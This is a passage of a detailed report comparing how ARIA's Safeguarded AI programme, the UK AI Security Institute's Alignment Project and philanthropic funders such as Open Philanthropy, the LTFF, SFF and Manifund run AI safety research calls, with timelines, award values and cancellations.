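From 11 February to 9 April 2025, ARIA looked for three to six teams to share £14.2 million. Applicants submitted a single proposal for one or both of the jobs described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025). One was to build a platform that stores models and safety rules, tracks changes to them and checks proofs. The other was to design the interface specialists would use to work with the platform. A railway engineer, for example, might use the interface to correct a model or to see that live data no longer matched it.

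ARIA's register for July to September 2025 lists nine Safeguarded AI agreements, worth £14.8 million in total. The last column matches them to calls by their dates, lengths and values.

| Recipient | Signed | Type | Months | Value | Probable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth Research | 9 July | Grant | 15 | £994,424 | Unclear |
| Manufacturing Technology Centre | 10 July | Contract | 3 | £99,975 | Planning awards |
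| Ink & Switch | 14 July | Contract | 42 | £3,202,021 | Software |
| Obsidian Systems | 14 July | Contract | 27 | £3,998,455 | Software |
| Recursive Safeguarding | 18 July | Grant | 3 | £106,750 | Planning awards |
| Hash | 30 July | Contract | 30 | £3,039,947 | Software |
| University College London | 30 July | Grant | 21 | £759,728 | Unclear |
| Topos Research UK | 4 September | Contract | 27 | £1,439,364 | Software |
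| Topos Institute | 4 September | Contract | 27 | £1,140,529 | Software |

The five probable software contracts come to £12.8 million, which is close to the £14.2 million available.

### The machine-learning organisation

ARIA planned to spend 31% of the programme's budget on one £18 million grant to a UK non-profit. The organisation would train AI systems to write models, reason about them, verify that actions are safe, and control equipment.

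Suppose a grid operator accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance that an action will overload a line. If the AI could prove the chance was below one in two million, the action would go ahead. If it could prove only that the chance was below one in 100,000, it would reject the action and switch to a more cautious controller, even if the true risk was tiny.

ARIA was concerned that someone might steal or misuse such a system. It didn't expect for-profit companies or universities to meet its standards for governance and security, so it barred them from hosting the work, although either could set up a separate non-profit to do it. The call for the full grant, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ran from 25 June to 1 October 2025. Applicants had up to ten pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation, such as how it would keep its non-profit status permanent.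 They also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

To help teams prepare, ARIA had already offered up to five of them a share of £1 million. Applicants for these planning awards had to submit a four-page proposal between 2 and 30 April 2025. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), each winning team would spend three and a half months on its full proposal, with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, and could meet Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's Scientific Director. Teams without a planning award could still apply for the £18 million.

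In both rounds ARIA judged teams on their ability to do the research, their plans for governance and security, their motivation and the benefit to the UK. Internal and external reviewers would read the full proposals, and the best teams would have a technical interview in November.

### How long the awards took

| Call | Published | Deadline | Window | Deadline to signature | Time to award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
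| Theory | 11 April 2024 | 28 May 2024 | 47 days | 85 days (one grant) | 132 days |
| Applications | 7 August 2024 | 2 October 2024 | 56 days | Up to 103 days (planned) | Up to 159 days (planned) |
| Socio-technical | 15 October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | 79 days | 95 days (one agreement) | 174 days |
| Software | 11 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 57 days | 96 to 148 days | 153 to 205 days |
| Planning awards | 2 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 28 days | 71 and 79 days | 99 and 107 days |
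| £18 million grant | 25 June 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 98 days | Cancelled | Cancelled |

The planning awards were the quickest, mainly because teams had only 28 days to apply. Even the slowest software contracts took 140 days less than SRI's AIQ contract with DARPA.

Negotiation seems to have been the longest part of the software call. If ARIA notified applicants on 7 May as planned, review took 28 days and negotiation took between 68 and 120, although ARIA had expected to sign within 56. ARIA had also hoped to sign the two planning awards within four weeks of notifying the winners, but they took 41 and 49 days, counting from the planned notification date.

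Procurement law can't explain these delays. It is unclear whether the extra time went on due diligence or on the talks over milestones, budgets and terms, and whether ARIA or the teams were slower.

The late signatures were a bigger problem for the planning teams, because the deadline for the £18 million call didn't move. The Manufacturing Technology Centre had 83 days between signature and deadline, and Recursive Safeguarding had 75. Both had less than the promised three and a half months unless they started work before they signed.

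These two awards also allow an unusually fair comparison between a contract and a grant, because they appear to come from the same call and are for similar sums over the same period. ARIA signed the Manufacturing Technology Centre's contract eight days before Recursive Safeguarding's grant. One pair can't show that contracts are generally faster, but it doesn't suggest that grants are.

### Milestones, ownership and larger awards

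Teams in the software call proposed their own quarterly milestones, which ARIA then revised with them. The teams report briefly on progress and costs each quarter. ARIA commits funding for the whole project but holds a "go/no-go" review after 12 months, when it can continue, redirect or end the work. By then, a platform team must show that it understands what the theory researchers need, and an interface team must have designed and tested a few screens.

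Ownership rules differ between parts of the programme:

- Software teams must release their code under two open-source licences and promise not to use any patents aggressively. ARIA wants rival companies and countries to be able to check each other's claims about AI systems with the same tools.
- Applications teams own what they make, but ARIA asks them to let the programme's other researchers use their data for non-commercial work.
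- Applicants for the £18 million grant had to propose their own rules, and the winner would have worked in a secure environment to prevent leaks.

ARIA told applicants in its tender notices for the theory and socio-technical calls that it could later add funding, scope and time to any contract. In January 2026 it more than doubled Topos Research UK's grant through an amendment, and it enlarged several more agreements that spring.

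| Recipient | Date of change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Research UK | 5 January 2026 | £475,146 | £1,072,446 |
| Hash | 12 April 2026 | £818,134 | £6,508,662 |
| Ink & Switch | 21 April 2026 | £3,202,021 | £4,915,284 |
| Topos Research UK | 12 May 2026 | £1,072,446 | £1,925,340 |
| Topos Institute | 19 May 2026 | £617,188 | £994,002 |
| Galois | 8 June 2026 | £177,006 | £3,384,131 |

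Amendments in the register aren't labelled by programme, so some of this money may belong to other work. Hash's amendment started from a much lower value than its £3 million software contract, so it seems to concern a different agreement. Galois's award is now 19 times its original size, having begun as a small "seed" contract in Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that Safeguarded AI grew out of.

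Ink & Switch received its increase nine months after signing, three months before its go/no-go review was due. But ARIA had told applicants in 2024 that any second phase of the theory and applications work would be open to newcomers, and its programme page lists no calls for a second phase. If ARIA amended existing contracts instead, it saved several months, but researchers who had missed the first theory call could not compete for the follow-on money.

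### The cancelled £18 million grant

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the cancellation to "a strategic pivot" without explaining further or giving a date. ARIA was still signing planning awards on 18 July 2025, so it probably decided to cancel after that. It is unclear whether ARIA told applicants before or after the 1 October deadline.

The date determines how much work teams lost. With a few weeks' warning, they could have stopped writing early, but by the deadline they would already have submitted up to 50 pages, found an organisation or planned a new one, and persuaded other funders to pledge £3.6 million.

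Applicants' spending isn't public either, but the planning awards allow a rough estimate. The Manufacturing Technology Centre's £99,975 would pay for two people for three months at about £16,700 each per month. That may well have covered its costs, especially as ARIA let planning teams charge for legal and accounting advice on setting up an organisation. A team without a planning award could have spent a similar amount and got nothing back.

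ARIA limited its own risk more successfully. It had set aside at most £1 million for planning before it had to commit £18 million, and it had warned applicants that it might fund nobody. These were sensible precautions for a large and unusual award. But the warning was about the quality of the teams. ARIA said it would have a high bar and might not be confident enough in any of them, so applicants had less reason to expect that it would stop wanting the work.

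ARIA may have made the change because commercial AI was improving quickly. It had asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI rather than from their own research. If commercial AI could soon write and check mathematical models well enough, a new £18 million organisation would add less. This is only a guess, and applicants can't use the Freedom of Information Act to find out ARIA's reasons.

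The cancellation also affected software teams that hadn't applied for the grant. Under ARIA's original schedule, the machine-learning organisation would approve their requirements in May 2026 and take over their code in 2027. ARIA signed the two Topos software contracts only 27 days before the £18 million call closed. After the cancellation, those teams needed a new user for their software and someone else to maintain it.

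ARIA could adapt the contracts because it can change milestones when a programme's priorities change. Between April and June 2026, it added £11.8 million to its agreements with the five organisations in the table above. This is about two-thirds of the value of the cancelled grant, but ARIA hasn't said whether any of the money came from that grant.

The episode shows that ARIA can abandon its largest planned award and keep the rest of a programme going. It didn't need its legal exemptions to do so, since DARPA officials can also cancel a call or withdraw its funding. ARIA's flexibility would have burdened applicants less if it had paid every serious team to prepare, or at least explained the decision in enough detail for them to judge whether to apply again.

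### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA now wants to show that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical computer systems and the equipment they control. It has turned the applications work into a new version of the technical area that once included the £18 million grant.

The new emphasis on security software is a marked change from the 2024 applications call, which left out verified software because ARIA thought AI researchers already regarded it as possible and valuable. ARIA preferred to work on power grids, transport and other physical systems, where proofs of safety were less familiar, but said it planned a separate call open to verified software.

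The first cybersecurity call had two tracks. "Blue teams" would build security-critical software and use AI to help prove that it is secure, while a "red team" would try to break it. For example, a blue team might write the part of a program that reads incoming messages and prove that no message can make it overwrite other data in memory. The red team could still find a way in if the proof assumed something false about the hardware or didn't cover the weakness used in the attack. ARIA also considered whether applicants could get their software into wide use, themselves or through partners.

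ARIA has since opened a second call, for blue teams only. Teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews applications each quarter. It expects to fund only a few projects and may make no awards in some quarters. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles and submit each verified system to a central red-teaming partner.

Short cycles suit a field that changes this quickly, because a team can change its methods between cycles far more easily than it can rewrite a two-year plan. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in eight weeks, and would grow about a hundredfold over one of the 27-month software contracts if the trend lasted that long.

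Getting into the programme could take much longer than a cycle, because a team that applies the day after a cut-off must wait about three months for the next batch, and then for review and negotiation. In its plans for mid-2026, ARIA listed a £10 million rolling call shared between Safeguarded AI and the Scaling Trust programme. It expected to publish the call in August and start agreements in December. If this is the same call, ARIA allowed about four months from publication to the start of work.

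ARIA says on its programme page that it will name the winners of the first cybersecurity call "in the coming months", and it gives no dates for the next review. Its register for April to June 2026 lists only amendments to Safeguarded AI agreements and no new ones, so the new direction had no publicly dated award by the end of June.

### Who does the work

Of the nine known agreements that ARIA signed between July and September 2025, seven were with organisations that it classes as small or medium-sized, and these received 94% of the money. The other two were with University College London and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, an industrial research centre.

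The performers fall into several groups:

- Software companies and independent laboratories: Ink & Switch, Obsidian Systems, Hash and Galois.
- Non-profit research organisations: the two Topos organisations, the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Timaeus Research, which received a six-month grant of £186,017 in February 2026.
- Universities and research centres: University College London and the Manufacturing Technology Centre.
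- Individuals: at least one, with the £51,560 theory grant.
- Smaller recipients that are harder to classify: Zeroth Research and Recursive Safeguarding.

None of them is a large defense contractor or a developer of leading language models. About 65% of the money in the five software contracts went to three organisations that appear to be American: Ink & Switch, Obsidian Systems and the Topos Institute. The contracts may pay for staff in Britain, so the share spent abroad could be lower.

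Most of these organisations could legally have answered a DARPA call such as AIQ, which accepted foreign applicants and didn't require security clearances, but DARPA's terms would have suited some of them poorly. The individual needed a small grant, and AIQ didn't offer ordinary grants. Obsidian Systems' contract was worth about £4 million, well above CLARA's $2 million ceiling. SABER required an American lead organisation with a secret facility, which would have ruled out nearly all of them.

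A legally eligible organisation also might not have applied. A small laboratory that designs software for writers and scientists may never look at a defence agency's calls, or may not want to work for the military. ARIA's offer of several million pounds for civilian research with open-source results probably did more to attract such a laboratory than any difference in contract law.

Galois is the clearest exception. It is an American company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software and has been a DARPA contractor for years. ARIA's move towards secure software brings the programme closer to Galois's usual business, and the company's award grew from £177,006 to nearly £3.4 million in June 2026. If the cybersecurity calls attract similar firms, ARIA's performers may come to resemble DARPA's.

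## Two open calls for alignment research in 2025: Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute

ARIA also helped back the Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in July 2025. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, an American funder that became Coefficient Giving in November, had published a call for similar research. The two calls don't fit well with the common assumption that private money moves faster than public money. AISI planned to choose its projects 56 to 70 days after the deadline for expressions of interest, whereas the times Open Philanthropy promised for each step add up to about 117 days. However, AISI announced its awards three months after the last date it had planned for decisions, and it is unclear how often Open Philanthropy kept its promises.

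### What the funders wanted

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, including in untested situations. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical research, marks the funder's favourites with stars, and warns that three areas would face a high bar.

One of the starred areas is estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in every million requests, the chance that a tester sees nothing wrong in 10,000 requests is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 99%. If the public sends that model 100 million requests daily, the disaster happens about 100 times a day. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that use the model's internal workings to estimate such a probability even when it is too small to measure by random sampling.

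The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. Another grant went to a team of economists who will study, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget. The two calls overlapped enough that some teams could reasonably have applied to both.

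### Open Philanthropy's call

Applicants to Open Philanthropy started with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April 2025. Staff reviewed each one as it arrived and expected to answer within two weeks. If the idea looked promising, they invited a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget, and recommended sending it within six weeks. Small grants would probably need only a short video call, but larger ones needed more discussion. Staff aimed to decide about two months after receiving the proposal.

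Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months and had more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest might pay only for access to commercial AI models, and the largest could fund a new research organisation.

Open Philanthropy wanted people to apply even if they were unsure. Its announcement (Open Philanthropy, 2025) described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. But an easy first step gives staff more to read, and the workload seems to have been hard to manage. After 15 April, the funder warned that replies to late and revised expressions of interest would be slower than normal because most staff had moved on to later stages.

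To spread out the work, it also dropped a 15 July deadline for full proposals. Teams could now submit in August or September, but the standard for acceptance would rise as staff turned to other projects. A team that used the extra time to improve its proposal might therefore have had a worse chance of being funded.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The call contributed to this growth, but the letter doesn't show how much of the money came through it, how many people applied or how long they waited, so the two weeks and two months remain untested promises. Testing them would require applicants' records of when they applied, heard back and received the money.

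### The Alignment Project

AISI opened its call on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic funders. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. Under the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025), expressions of interest were due on 10 September, and AISI would name the shortlist a week later. Each shortlisted team would then spend four weeks improving its plan with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by AISI. Full applications were due on 15 October, and AISI aimed to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November.

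The sponsor could not sit on the panel that judged the full application. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks helping a team may want it to win. At Open Philanthropy, the investigator who talks to the applicant also writes the case for the grant. This means no new group has to learn about the project, but the funder has less protection against one person's misplaced enthusiasm.

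AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of applicants and 59% of the shortlist. About 700 of the rejected teams had written only the short first form, whereas every team rejected in ARIA's theory call for Safeguarded AI had written a full proposal.

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 205 days after the call opened and 93 days after the last planned decision date. The actual time to award may have been shorter. Ministers may have saved the news for an international AI summit in India, which closed that day, and AISI could have told the teams and signed agreements weeks earlier.

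A real delay also has plausible explanations. This was AISI's first round, and it had allowed only a week after the deadline for shortlisting, before it knew how many applications would arrive. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. By February, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other new partners had joined, and the total had grown by £12 million. The extra money probably let AISI support more projects, but deciding which funder would pay for each one may have taken time.

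If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. The February press release described the money as available for research, but the AI Security Institute's later 2026 web page, *The Alignment Project*, describes it as already awarded in the first round.

### The timetables compared

| Step | Open Philanthropy, as promised | Alignment Project, as planned |
|---|---|---|
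| Expression of interest to first answer | 14 days | 7 days |
| First answer to full proposal | Up to 42 days recommended | 28 days |
| Full proposal to decision | About 61 days | 21 to 35 days |
| Total | About 117 days | 56 to 70 days |

Part of the difference is the time each funder gave teams to write full proposals. If a team had sent Open Philanthropy its proposal after four weeks, as AISI required, the total would have been about 103 days.

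The AISI column is also based on a team that applied on the last day. AISI planned to answer everyone at once, so a team that applied on 30 July would have waited 98 to 112 days for a decision. That is about as long as the wait at Open Philanthropy, which answered teams sooner if they applied sooner. AISI's schedule was clearly faster only for teams that applied near the deadline.

These figures leave out the wait before a team applies, so they aren't comparable with the times to award in earlier sections. The Alignment Project's planned time to award was 105 to 119 days, if teams signed within a week of the decision. That is close to the 99 and 107 days ARIA took to sign its two planning awards.

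### From decision to money

AISI planned to check each applicant's legal registration and finances before judging the quality of its idea. This means checking hundreds of teams that will not win, but it should leave less to do after the decision. Open Philanthropy made its awards conditional on legal checks, so it could check only the teams it wanted to fund. Those teams then had to wait for the checks to finish before they could be paid.

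AISI used a standard agreement for grants from its own department and would not negotiate it. Winners were to sign within a week and hold a first project meeting within two weeks of signing. Other funders in the group could set different terms, so how long a team waited might depend on which funder paid for its project.

Teams still had to wait for payment after signing. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. On the fastest planned schedule, a team would receive its agreement on 5 November, sign on 12 November and start on 26 November. It could first claim payment when its first month of work ended on 26 December, 149 days after the call opened. Until then, like ARIA's recipients, it would have to cover its own costs.

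After deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy usually recommends that a donor-advised fund pay it. Such a fund is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the money and acts on the donor's advice. The 2025 call sets no time limit for the legal checks or payment, so a researcher who resigns from a job when the grant is approved can't tell from the call when the first payment will arrive.

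University overheads can cause further delay. Open Philanthropy limited them to 10% of a project's direct costs. If a laboratory needed $200,000 for salaries and computing and its university normally added 50% for overheads, the university would want $100,000 but could receive only $20,000, and someone would have to agree to give up the other $80,000. Open Philanthropy offered to route the grant through the university's gift office if the university waived overheads on gifts, but its staff and the university would still have to arrange this after the grant was approved. AISI covered all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration, which should have left less to negotiate.

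### Who could apply

Both calls were open to researchers in many countries. AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. AISI accepted independent researchers and would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive the money. Open Philanthropy encouraged graduate students to apply, for example if they needed more computing power for an ambitious project.

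AISI offered grants to universities and non-profits but told companies that they might receive venture capital instead. A start-up that took venture capital would have to give up shares, which ARIA doesn't normally require. Organisations that sell goods or services could also be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in certain UK grants over three financial years.

Applications came from 42 countries, but the funded projects are in only eight. It is unclear whether the difference reflects the quality of the proposals, the checks on applicants or the preferences of particular funders.

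### What a private funder can skip

A private funder doesn't have to hold an open competition. It doesn't have to publish selection criteria or wait 45 days for proposals, as DARPA must under a broad agency announcement, and rejected applicants generally can't appeal. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders in the field, Coefficient Giving usually finds its AI safety grants through its own research rather than applications.

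Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The money will help him establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. No other mathematician had the chance to propose a better institute. The 12 days don't include the legal checks or the payment, which come after approval.

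Open Philanthropy chose to give up much of this freedom in its 2025 call, presumably because it wanted to hear from researchers its staff didn't already know. It advertised the money, published eligibility rules for each research area and invited submissions of hundreds of words from anyone interested.

A shortage of people who can judge the work is still the main thing slowing a private funder. In *New roles on my team* (2023), a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy describes how few people had worked on its technical AI safety grants. The grantmaker started in late 2022, soon spent all their time on emergency grants after another funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed, and had made one hire before a larger recruitment round. By 2026, the *Bulletin* estimated that Coefficient Giving had the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on AI safety, but the funder still describes staff time as the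 main limit on what it can do.

A shortage of staff can also keep people from applying. In a related call, Open Philanthropy hoped to accept expressions of interest indefinitely but warned that it might have to pause if it didn't have enough people to evaluate them.

Awards to foreign recipients can also take longer. According to a listing of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, charities outside the United States may need extra checks. A laboratory in Brazil, for instance, might have to send proof of its legal status and wait for a review, while an American university would already be on file.

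### Does the source of the money set the pace?

The planned timetables suggest that it doesn't. AISI, a government body, set the shorter schedule for teams that applied near the deadline by fixing the dates in advance and refusing to negotiate its own agreement, which a philanthropy could also do. Some of AISI's money came from private backers, including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, so the two calls aren't a clean contrast between public and private funding.

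Changes within Coefficient Giving provide better evidence. It revised its approval process for the 2025 call so that the technical team could move faster. By 2026, a typical grant in its AI safety and biosecurity work needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder had removed other steps that caused delay. Its largest donor stayed the same, so the source of the money can't explain any gain in speed. DARPA's programme managers also need only one other official's approval, yet SRI's AIQ contract took 345 days, which suggests that having few approvers isn't enough to make awards fast.

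Public bodies can also save time by avoiding an open call. ARIA planned to hire a consultant through a direct award in less than a month. This is roughly comparable to the 12 days for Tsimerman's grant, although ARIA's figure is only a planned time and the award was not for research.

The advantage of private money may come more from how easily the funder can change its rules. Coefficient Giving's managers could decide on their own to shorten its approval process. AISI would probably need agreement from other parts of government, and from its partners, to drop a check or pay grants in advance.

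Comparing two calls can't settle the question. They differed in the size of their grants, the number of funders and the experience of their staff, and any of these could affect the pace. AISI was running its first round, which is likely to be slower than later ones. There are also no actual decision times for Open Philanthropy's call to compare with AISI's announcement. A much better test would take teams that applied to both funders with similar projects and compare when each funder answered, signed and paid.

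### When a funder changes its plans

Fast-moving funders can also withdraw quickly. In a separate call, the *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving planned to give about $8 million to $10 million for proposals received by 6 February 2026. Some of this work would have counted as AI assurance. One suggested topic was calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence.

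On 25 February, 19 days after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. This was still within the six to eight weeks it had allowed for responses. It contacted all the applicants and promised to continue evaluating their proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. At $550,000 per project, the middle of its stated range, $9 million would have paid for about 16 projects. In its update to the call, it did not give a new number of projects or explain the decision.

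The applicants probably lost less work than the teams that prepared for ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant, because the first submission was short. But the change lowered their chances after they had already decided to apply. The fund most likely to renew the winners' grants will also no longer exist.

Applicants to public programmes face a similar risk, as the Alignment Project shows. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan in March. By August, AISI said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It had told applicants rejected in the first round that they could revise their proposals and try again, but those who spent the spring revising had no second round to enter.

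AISI is part of a government department, so applicants can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask why AISI changed its plans, although officials might withhold part of the answer. The Act gives applicants no such right against Coefficient Giving or ARIA.

Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened. It is unclear whether his new role had anything to do with AISI's decision. The grant is several times larger than the whole Alignment Project, but it supports one organisation. A mathematician who had hoped to apply to AISI in the summer of 2026 might find a job at Resolution, but that would do little for someone who wanted to stay at their own university and hire a student.

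## Small, fast philanthropic grants and their delays

Coefficient Giving allowed about four months for the staged review in its 2025 call, so philanthropy's reputation for speed probably comes from smaller funders. The best known in AI safety are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Manifund. Each has at times let one or two people approve a grant, and they have funded people who would struggle to get a DARPA contract. But they have had difficulty staying fast. The LTFF took 29 days to answer a typical applicant in 2022 and early 2023, stopped processing payments for two months in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

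### Fast Grants and its 48-hour promise

The model for this kind of funding is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started in 2020. According to Fortune (2023), they worried that the US National Institutes of Health was funding COVID-19 research too slowly. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, they offered $10,000 to $500,000 and promised applicants a decision within 48 hours. The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in a week. RealKM (2021) reports that they still began paying out within days and made more than 260 grants during 2020. It is unclear how often reviewers met the 48-hour deadline.

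*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports the organisers' later survey of recipients, in which 32% said the money had sped up their work by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Recipients had to guess what they would have done otherwise, and gratitude may have influenced their answers. A survey of rejected applicants could have helped check these answers by showing how many went ahead with money from elsewhere.

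Fast Grants also had an easier job than the AI safety funders because it accepted only lead scientists at academic institutions who were already working on COVID-19. Each winner therefore had a laboratory and an employer that could receive the money, whereas many LTFF applicants had neither.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's response times

The LTFF began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds connected to the effective altruism movement. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 each on average, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). In its later years, most of the money went to work on AI risk. Usually, one part-time fund manager assessed each application and the chair checked the result.

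EA Funds used to promise Long-Term Future Fund applicants a decision within six weeks, and typically within three, according to a statement quoted in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, reports a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. A few very long waits can produce a gap like that. Both figures measure the time to a decision, so applicants received the money later.

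Bergal attributed the delays mainly to the fund's growth. It made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and nobody had the authority to enforce their deadlines. Bergal had also replaced three fixed application rounds a year with rolling applications. She thought this brought in better projects, but each manager then had to track dozens of separate deadlines instead of planning around one busy fortnight. She checked most decisions, so she became a bottleneck. Hiring less experienced managers didn't help much, because she felt she had to reread the applications they had assessed.

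The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors, made this worse in late 2022. More people applied to the LTFF, and each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere.

The LTFF's income was also uncertain. Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of its funding. In 2023 it switched to matching, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, so each $1 drop in other donations reduced the fund's income by $3. One project, AISS, ran out of money while waiting for a decision, and its organiser later learned that the LTFF had also been short of money.

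The organiser of AISS cared more about being told what was happening than about getting a faster answer. *Uncommon career advice*, by another former applicant, proposes that grantmakers set a fixed date for each decision and try to miss it less often, even if the average wait stays the same. This seems right for someone choosing between a grant and a job offer that will soon expire. University researchers can usually tolerate more uncertainty. Their projects often start six months or more after the grant arrives, according to a commenter on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (an applicant's complaint about one of the LTFF's sister funds), and professors draw a salary during those months.

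### Speculation grants and the six-month round

SFF recommends how to spend money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It uses a slow process and a fast one.

The slow process is a grant round in which about a dozen recommenders judge the applications. Each recommender estimates how valuable another dollar would be to a project, given how much the project would already have. For example, a recommender might value a laboratory's first $100,000 highly because it pays for the key researcher, and value the next $100,000 much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that software then works out how the money would be divided if Tallinn relied on different recommenders to different degrees. A round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main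 round closed on 22 April, and SFF's rules for the year allow payment as late as 31 December. That would be 253 days after the deadline, almost as long as the 268 days SRI waited for its AIQ contract from DARPA.

Speculation grants are SFF's fast process. SFF gives budgets to volunteers, called speculators, who can approve requests at any time of year. One speculator's approval appears to be enough. SFF adjusts each budget according to how later grant rounds turn out, which should encourage speculators to back projects that the recommenders will also like. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, but SFF sets no limit on how long a speculator may take to approve a request.

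SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applicants normally need one to enter a round, so this figure is not an approval rate. The share of all applicants who receive one could be far lower.

### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund uses regranting, which means giving a chosen person (a regrantor) a budget for grants that they can award without anyone else's agreement. For its 2025 programme it raised $2.25 million and gave AI safety experts budgets of at least $100,000 each. Manifund says that "when needed" it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after the regrantor submits the recommendation.

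Manifund publishes every grant, and its *Where regrantors give* lists 146 between April 2025 and June 2026, with a median of about $6,500. More than a third were below $5,000, the bottom of the range Manifund advertises. Several paid for AI assurance work, such as $41,000 for a study of how models choose cyberattacks and $5,000 for testing methods of auditing a model's alignment. The list gives the month of each grant but not when the person applied, so readers can't use it to confirm that grants take a week.

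| Funder | Who decides | Usual sum | Stated time | Latest published measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, until 2026 | One fund manager, checked by the chair | About $35,000 on average in 2022–23 | Six weeks at most, typically three | Median 29 days to a response, January 2022 to April 2023 |
| SFF speculation grants | Apparently one speculator | Not given in the 2026 rules | Usually paid within a month of approval | None found |
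| SFF main round | A panel of recommenders, then Tallinn | Not given in the 2026 rules | Six to eight months | None found |
| Manifund | One regrantor | Median about $6,500 in 2025–26 | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | None found |

### Paying people who have no employer

Manifund's list of grants includes $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety research and $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo. DARPA's contracts are a poor fit for such awards because they carry accounting and sometimes security requirements. Even ARIA gives very little of its money to individuals.

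Informal teams can do useful assurance work. In January 2024 a Manifund regrantor gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to hire consultants. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the project produced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions that test whether a model has dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Researchers now use the benchmark to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

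A charity that wants to fund an independent researcher has to show that the money serves a charitable purpose, and an individual has no charity registration as evidence. A fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that takes legal responsibility for a project, can solve this by receiving the grant and passing the money on. SFF won't recommend money for independent researchers unless they already have an agreement with a sponsor. They have to arrange this before applying, so funders' response times don't include the weeks it takes.

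Manifund acts as the sponsor for its own grants, so recipients don't have to find one, and asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in the summer of 2026, also handles the checks and payments for individuals. It charges 3% and pays its evaluators another 2%, which comes to $2,000 on a $40,000 grant. The extra step can also delay payment. When EA Funds considered sending some of its grants through Manifund, the money might have taken two weeks to reach the recipient, according to notes on the plan.

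### The 2025 pause and the end of the LTFF

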